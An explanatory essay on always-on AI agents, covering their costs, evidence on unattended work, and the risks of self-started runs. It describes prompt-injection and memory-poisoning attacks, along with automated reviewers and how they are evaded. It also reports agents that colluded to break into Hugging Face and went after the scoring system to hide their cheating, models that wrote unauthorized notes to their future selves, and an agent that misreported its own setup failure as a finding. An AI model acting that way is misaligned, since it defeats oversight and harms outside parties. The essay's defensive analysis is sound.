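The agent also spends other people's money, both when it buys tickets and when it runs. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that price, a half-hourly heartbeat that rereads the full conversation would cost about $38 a day, or more than $1,100 a month. By comparison, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to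 $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

Somebody also has to keep the system running. On a home setup, the owner renews the server, installs updates and replaces expired logins. With Dots or Muse, the company does most of this, and it can also change the model or close the service.

### Could an agent support itself?

An agent with no operator would have to earn more than it spent, keep its accounts and repair its own software. Researchers have mostly tested the necessary tasks separately, such as renting a server, copying a model's files or doing paid work. Agents can do a growing share of these tasks, but there does not seem to be a published case of an agent that combined them and kept itself running for months without anyone paying its bills.

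The best evidence on whether agents can earn money comes from the Remote Labor Index, which gives them real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model.

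Still, an agent at that level would satisfy about one client in six. It also had up to 24 hours of computing time per project and help from a second agent, which criticized the work so that the first could revise it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The agents didn't have to find clients, agree on a price or collect payment, all of which a self-supporting agent would have to do.

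Mowshowitz mentions a more informal attempt, in which Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. Even if such a business makes money, a person chose the goal and started the work.

### Evidence on long and open-ended work

An agent given a goal, money and accounts may still fail to do the work well enough. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose measuring how much help it needs. A tester picks a score $T$ that counts as success and runs the agent with no help. If it falls short, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches $T$. The least help it needs to reach $T$ determines its autonomy level.

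The result depends heavily on $T$. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the round published in November 2026 met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Both models are therefore at L5 for this work if $T$ is an average of 60%, but neither is if $T$ is the full employee standard.

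An average of 82% doesn't mean that an employer could leave 82% of the work to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the October round, explains that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that a person would have to find and fix the mistakes in every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

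A better timer or a larger memory wouldn't have prevented that mistake. The agent had all the information it needed to find the fault in its own set-up, but misread it. In the November round, models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, so asking an agent to check itself is a poor substitute for a reviewer.

Long projects with many documents are harder still. The AA-Briefcase benchmark gives models several weeks of Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half the criteria. Requiring every criterion is a harsh standard, and human professionals might miss some too.

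OpenAI's figures come from ordinary work, not a benchmark. In a second report on research acceleration, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, the company estimated how often its agents finished tasks from its researchers with no intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
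|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on both groups at least doubled in seven months. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the gain may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

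These figures count only unaided successes. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. A record that counts assisted successes can make an agent look very capable even if it depends on a person to redirect it at the right moment, and nobody is there to do that in an unattended run.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how the length of a task affects a model's chance of success. Length here means how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. From a curve fitted to the results, METR calculates the task length $H_p$ at which it predicts a success rate of $p$. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March post on its methods:

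$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a task length of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.53. By the same formula, the task length would be about 14 minutes at 90% success and about three minutes at 95%.

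The last two numbers are rough, because they extend the curve well beyond the levels METR normally reports, and METR corrected its fitting method in March. Opus 4.6 is also several models old. But the steep drop explains how an agent can do a two-day job impressively and still be a poor choice for work that nobody will check. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if someone reviews the results, but one that works while its owner sleeps needs a success rate closer to 95%.

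In a more recent assessment, published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Rundown AI points out that these gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

### Does permission or competence hold agents back?

This evidence could mean that only permission now stands between current agents and full autonomy. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's approval was the only step left. The drafter also needs only approval if it has already found the right seat.

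This reading also fits the view of Feng, McDonald and Zhang that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action, which leaves it with little autonomy.

The other reading is that the approvals exist because agents aren't yet good enough at open-ended work. Mollick's "almost" is consistent with this, since he finds that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on tests of office and freelance work wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

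The timidity of agents in Proactivity-Gym also counts against the first reading, because they often had permission to act and didn't use it.

The two readings are easier to compare with a small calculation. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent's choice is bad, $L$ the loss if nobody catches it, and $r$ the cost of having a person check first. If a check would catch every bad choice, it makes sense to let the agent act alone when

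$$q\,L < r$$

Suppose the agent picks a bad flight 5% of the time and a bad ticket wastes $300. Buying without asking then has an expected loss of $15. During the day, the traveller can check the choice in two minutes, so the agent should ask. At 2:20 a.m., asking means waiting until 6:15. If waiting carries a one-in-four chance of losing a seat worth $200 to the traveller, its expected loss is $50, so the agent should buy. But an agent that was wrong 54% of the time, as OpenAI's agents were on the two-to-four-hour tasks, would have an expected loss of $162 from buying and should wait.

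The first reading is right wherever owners and companies keep approvals that $q$ and $L$ no longer justify. This is quite plausible for rebooking a flight, where the options are few and the fare has a known limit. The owner can also reduce $L$ without using a better model, for example by allowing only refundable tickets.

For open-ended work, the evidence for the second reading is much stronger. $q$ is high, and $L$ is hard to limit because a mistaken finding can mislead everyone who builds on it. But permission can follow quickly once $q$ falls. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

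## What risks grow when no person starts the action

An agent with permission to buy a ticket at 2:20 a.m. may save the traveller's seat, but if it buys the wrong one, the traveller is asleep and can't step in. Agents may be more dangerous in general when no person starts the action, because making a request forces someone to think about the task first. Without a request, people also notice mistakes late, and the agent's memory can carry them into later runs. An always-on agent watches more channels, so it reads more text from strangers, and a company can run thousands of such agents at once.

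These points are all partly right, but most of the risks also exist when a person starts the work, so it matters how much each risk grows when no one does.

### What a request checks

When a traveller types "Find me a flight that arrives before noon", the request gives the agent a current purpose and a limit. The traveller is also waiting for the answer and will probably notice if it is strange.

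A standing instruction is much weaker evidence of what the owner wants now than a new request is. A heartbeat that sends the line "Anything urgent?" every half hour starts 1,440 runs in 30 days, and the owner may have thought about the wording only once. The owner may since have returned from a trip or changed jobs, but the harness keeps calling the model with the same line.

An agent can also keep its access after the task that prompted the approval is done. After a Dot's owner approves a saved login, the Dot stays signed in to that website until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The traveller might approve an airline login at 6 p.m. to check a baggage rule. If the session is still open at 2:20 a.m., an unattended run could use it to change the booking.

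One remedy is to check each action instead of the start of the run. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let owners of Dots set their preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts. The traveller's rule might allow searches at any hour but require approval for every purchase, whatever triggered the run.

A person's request is a weaker check on long jobs than on short ones. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug and then goes to lunch has approved the goal but not the hundreds of commands the agent may run to reach it. In this respect, a long run that a person started is much like one that a timer started.

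### Approvals that nobody reads

If people approve requests without reading them, removing the person takes away very little protection. Gomes and McPeak argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that frequent permission prompts create their own safety problem, because people stop reading them carefully. They were writing for Cursor, which makes a coding agent and has an interest in selling an alternative to prompts, but OpenAI found similar behaviour among its own staff.

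By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. It needs approval for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approval prompts frustrated users, and that some switched to a mode with no enforced limits. A "sizable minority" let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python" outside the sandbox, a permission that covers almost anything a program can do.

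OpenAI's replacement, Auto-review, has a separate agent review each request to leave the sandbox. (Grok Bot's Auto Review is a different product.) The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it tells Codex why, and Codex can look for a safer method. The harness ends the run after repeated refusals, partly to stop Codex from trying different wordings until one gets through.

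In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asks the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720.

OpenAI tested the reviewer mainly on invented cases. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted, for example by doing something irreversible. It also stopped 99.3% of actions in three categories of attack that used planted instructions. That rate fell to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

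Suppose 10 of the 720 requests are dangerous. A tired person who reads one request in ten carefully, and recognizes every danger among those, stops one dangerous action on average. A reviewer that catches 90% of dangerous requests stops nine. To do better, the person would have to read more than nine requests in ten carefully.

This comparison probably makes the reviewer look better than it is, because real dangers may look different from invented ones. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. It doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had already approved, which shows that it rarely gets in the way but doesn't show that the actions were safe.

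Fatigue is a much stronger argument against approvals than against requests. A person can click "approve" for the fiftieth time that day without thinking, but asking for a flight takes some thought about the flight. Auto-review also relies on requests, since it allows some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them. During a heartbeat, such a reviewer may have only a vague checklist and some old messages to compare the action with. OpenAI's results come from coding sessions and invented cases, so they don't show how well a reviewer would judge work that nobody requested.

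### Mistakes that wait until morning

People see less of an unattended run even if they are awake. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a user's message starts a run, the agent may explain what it is doing, and the user can correct it. Background runs are often silent. Most users never see the tool calls in either kind of run. Those who choose to display them get more output than they can follow, because an always-on agent produces it day and night.

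Suppose the agent buys a bad $300 ticket at 2:20 and fails to record the purchase. Seven more half-hourly runs start before the traveller wakes at 6:15. If the agent buys another $300 ticket on each run, the traveller has eight tickets and a bill for $2,400. A person watching the first purchase would probably have stopped the agent after $300. A spending limit of $300 a night would also stop it there, even with no one watching, whereas a limit of $300 per purchase would allow all eight.

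An activity log helps the owner find out what happened, but only if somebody reads it. The log is more useful if it also shows who did what. To run persistent agents inside the company, OpenAI combines sandboxing and Auto-review with agent identity, observability and trusted "control-plane" services, which manage other programs from outside. An agent with its own identity has its own account, so the log can separate its actions from its owner's, and an administrator can block the agent without locking out the person. Observability means staff can reconstruct what the system did from its records.

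Owners can pause a Dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A stop control needs to cancel future timers as well as the current run, or the next heartbeat will start the work again. It also can't reverse a completed action, such as a ticket purchase, and it doesn't help an owner who doesn't know that anything is wrong.

Late discovery matters only if the mistake has an effect before somebody looks. If the agent spends the night preparing a bad list of flights, the traveller can throw it away at 6:15 and lose little except time. A person who is present can also miss a mistake. The traveller could easily fail to notice that a ticket is for the wrong day, even at noon with the agent's message on the screen.

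### More channels bring more untrusted text

A prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. It is "indirect" if it arrives in something like an email or a web page rather than in a message typed to the agent. It works because the model receives the owner's instructions and the attacker's text in the same context window and has to use the text itself to tell them apart.

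*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents of this kind insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access to the computer. Each may be manageable alone. An agent that reads hostile emails but can't send or change anything might write a misleading summary, while one that can also open files and use the network might send out private documents.

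An agent that can start without a prompt is more exposed to attack. A prompted assistant reads a hostile email only if its user asks about that email or the inbox, but an agent with an email trigger may read every message that gets through its filter, including at night. Each new channel lets more people send the agent messages. Most of them have no reason to attack anyone, but an attacker needs only one of those channels to reach the agent.

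A small chance of success per attempt can add up. Let $r$ be the share of attempts an agent resists. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$P_n = 1 - r^n$$

and this reaches one half when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln r}$$

This example uses a resistance rate of 97.13%, an unconfirmed figure that has circulated for OpenAI's defences against indirect prompt injection. With $r = 0.9713$, the formula gives $n \approx 23.8$, so an attacker would have roughly an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts, or in less than a month at one hostile email a day. Reaching the same chance would take 99 attempts at Auto-review's measured rate of 99.3%, but only seven at the wider figure of 90.2%.

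The real number could be much higher or lower, because attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 2.87% of hostile texts always work on a given model and the rest never do. Sending 24 different texts then gives about an even chance that at least one works, but sending the same text 24 times leaves the chance at 2.87%. But a text that works on one person's agent will probably work on many others that use the same model. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an open-source agent and send only the texts that worked, so an average over ordinary test cases may be a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker succeeds.

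Several defences in a row can help a great deal. If a planted instruction gets past the agent 2.87% of the time and past a separate reviewer 0.7% of the time, and the two fail independently, an attacker would need about 3,450 attempts for a 50% chance of getting past both. But both defences are language models, often from the same company, so a text that misleads one may well mislead the other.

An isolated workspace limits the damage from an attack even when the model doesn't recognize the attack. OpenAI gives each Dot a protected workspace, and Muse uses separate virtual machines for the same purpose. Isolation protects other customers better than it protects the agent's owner. If the traveller's agent follows a planted instruction, it can't open another customer's files, but it can still misuse anything the traveller has connected, such as the inbox or the airline account.

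### Whose interests does a suggestion serve?

An outsider can also influence an agent without getting it to break any rule. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied companies that use their own product descriptions to steer other people's agents. Such a company controls only the text about its product. It can't see the user's private information, give the agent new permissions or change the facts about any option.

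In the traveller's case, a hotel's page might contain text telling agents to favour that hotel. The agent has details of the noon meeting that the hotel lacks, so it can accurately tell the traveller that the hotel is a short walk from the meeting and offer to arrange an early check-in. It may not promote a cheaper hotel on the same street in this way.

GPT-5 served as the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, played the users. The tasks covered shopping, travel, software and work, and each offered three options. The company's option always met the user's core requirements, but it was sometimes worse than the others on quality and cost. Each combination of environment and simulated user had 144 cases, each with a neutral version and a steering version of the text.

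In all 18 combinations, users chose the company's option more often with steering. The average increase was 77.4 percentage points in the phone-like environment that Nathani and colleagues built, and 47.0 and 33.7 points in the other two environments.

Accurately linking the product to the user's needs was the most persuasive part and mattered more than extra detail about the proposal. In longer conversations, the company's aim could also affect how the agent answered objections, even if the user never accepted the proposal.

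Requiring approval doesn't solve this problem, because the user approves the suggestion. It may be true and useful, but the agent has stopped comparing the options fairly. The harness could take prices and arrival times for all the options directly from the booking system and show them next to the recommendation. This might help, but it wouldn't cover qualities that are harder to put in a table.

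All the users were simulated, so real people might be more or less sceptical. The users had also delegated the decision to the agent, so the same text could steer an assistant that somebody had prompted. A proactive agent adds occasions for steering. People who receive a suggestion they didn't ask for have probably not compared the alternatives themselves, so they have less reason to doubt it.

### An instruction planted in memory

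Most prompt injections have to work before the session ends, because the injected text then disappears from the context. Persistent memory removes this limit. Suppose an email gets the agent to save the note "The traveller prefers refunds to rebooking." Three weeks later, an airline cancels a flight, and the agent finds the note and accepts a refund instead of rebooking, even if the email has since been deleted.

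In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a single email could plant a false memory in an AI agent. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible reply didn't reveal the attack, and the memory changed what the agent did in a later session. The false memories included both facts and preferences. The attacker had only one attempt and could not see the agent's settings or replies.

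The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built on Claude Code's software with Sonnet 4.6. With a sample this small, the true rates could be about ten percentage points higher or lower. The attack also worked on Hermes Agent and on a memory store built with Mem0, and it remained effective against several kinds of defence. Both models are old by December 2026, so newer ones may resist better. But these rates are far above the few per cent used in the arithmetic above, and at such rates the first email would probably be enough.

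The attack is dangerous mainly because a saved note may not show where a claim came from. If a stranger's email contains "cancel the booking", a careful agent treats this as the stranger's wish. But once the agent has saved "the traveller prefers refunds", the note looks like something the traveller said. Grok Bot's rule that only the user's own messages count as requests would help only if each note included a reliable record of its source.

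Bad notes can also arise without an attacker. When a long task fills the context window, the harness can have the model write a summary and continue from that, which is called compaction. OpenAI disclosed in September that some models in training had written unauthorized instructions into these summaries. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour. The cases were few and occurred in training, not in a product, but they suggest that a harness shouldn't trust a note just because its own agent wrote it.

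The most practical safeguard is to label every note with its source and let the agent consult notes when choosing an action, but never treat them as permission to act. The agent could then use the supposed preference for refunds to decide which options to show first, but would still have to ask before giving up the seat. A planted note could still bias the agent's choice. The owner should also be able to list and delete recent notes, because a planted note will still be there when a paused agent restarts.

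A planted note can also affect assistants that act only when prompted. Background runs make the attack worse because the agent may read the email, save the note and later act on it with no one present at any stage.

### Many agents at once

Agents can cause everyday problems even when each one does its job well. Suppose an airline cancels a flight with 150 passengers, and each passenger has an agent that holds two refundable seats while its owner sleeps. The agents now hold 300 seats for 150 people. Later flights look full, and a traveler without an agent can't find a seat.

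A large number of agents also changes the effect of rare faults. Suppose a serious mistake affects one account in 10,000 on an average day. With 10 million accounts, about the number Muse had by October, independent mistakes would affect about 1,000 people a day, and a company could probably help them all. If the same average came from a shared flaw that affected every account on one day in 10,000, 10 million people would need help that day. Agents that share a model, a harness and a timer are closer to the second case than human assistants are.

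The best-known case of many agents acting together happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands and says they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

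Ajeya Cotra of METR told Sabin that after the agents had found the answers, they kept coordinating and turned their attention to the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Cotra compared this to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage and try to swap it. An activity log is therefore a poor safeguard if the agents can reach it, so a harness should store the log where they can't change it.

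The volume of records was another problem. Cotra and two other researchers had six days at OpenAI to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. Even without the transcripts, three people working eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents for the analysis, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They don't believe it deceived them, but Sabin reports that they can't confirm this.

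The break-in is weak evidence about self-started action, because people had launched the evaluation. It is much better evidence that a human trigger doesn't keep later actions within the purpose of the original request. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, but the request to complete a test set off the events that led to one. If anything, this counts against the idea that the lack of a human trigger is the main source of danger.

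It also shows the limits of isolation. Cotra called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, since more capable agents with the same motives would look for new holes. OpenAI had seen agents leave their test environments as early as May. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, instead describes several layers of protection: sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment once the public can use it.

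### From a wrong ticket to a catastrophe

Most of the harm described so far is everyday harm that falls on the owner or a limited number of other people. A refund, an apology or a corrected record can repair much of it. A catastrophe would involve something like mass deaths or lasting damage to systems such as power and water supplies. The same kinds of failure could contribute to a catastrophe, but it would also require several other conditions.

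One is the ability to cause damage on that scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Dots launched on Astra, so this capability is no longer limited to models that only researchers use, though OpenAI required stronger safeguards before release.

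A second condition is that the agent has "the right tools and access". A Dot with a calendar and an airline login doesn't have access to a power station's controls, and would have to gain it without being blocked. Something would also have to direct the agent towards the harm, such as a malicious user, a planted instruction or a goal that emerged from training. The Hugging Face agents didn't appear to be trying to damage anything, but their strong focus on their score was enough to lead them to break in.

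Finally, people would have to fail to stop the agent in time. A stop control works while the agent runs on a company's servers and somebody is watching. It would fail against an agent that had copied itself elsewhere and could support itself, though there is no published case of an agent doing this for months. All of these conditions must hold at once, so removing any one, for example by limiting access, can prevent the catastrophe.

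Self-starting mostly affects the last condition, by giving an agent more hours in which nobody is watching and more chances to continue after a failure. It does little to explain deliberate misuse, where the danger comes from the person who starts the action. Requiring a human request before every run would not stop an attacker, who could make the request.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects, which is a reason to look beyond the agents themselves. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

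For the traveller, resilience could mean an airline that rejects duplicate bookings and a bank that can reverse a payment the next morning. These measures work whether a person, a timer or an attacker started the purchase, and they don't require anyone to predict what the next model will do. They reduce the loss from a bad action, but not the chance that an agent takes one.

This is probably the better approach to many everyday harms, because no reviewer or model will catch every mistake. It is less convincing as the main defence against catastrophes, which may happen too fast for institutions to respond and cause damage they can't reverse. Preparation still helps in those cases. For example, a hospital can recover much faster from a cyberattack if it already has offline backups and staff who have practised working without computers.
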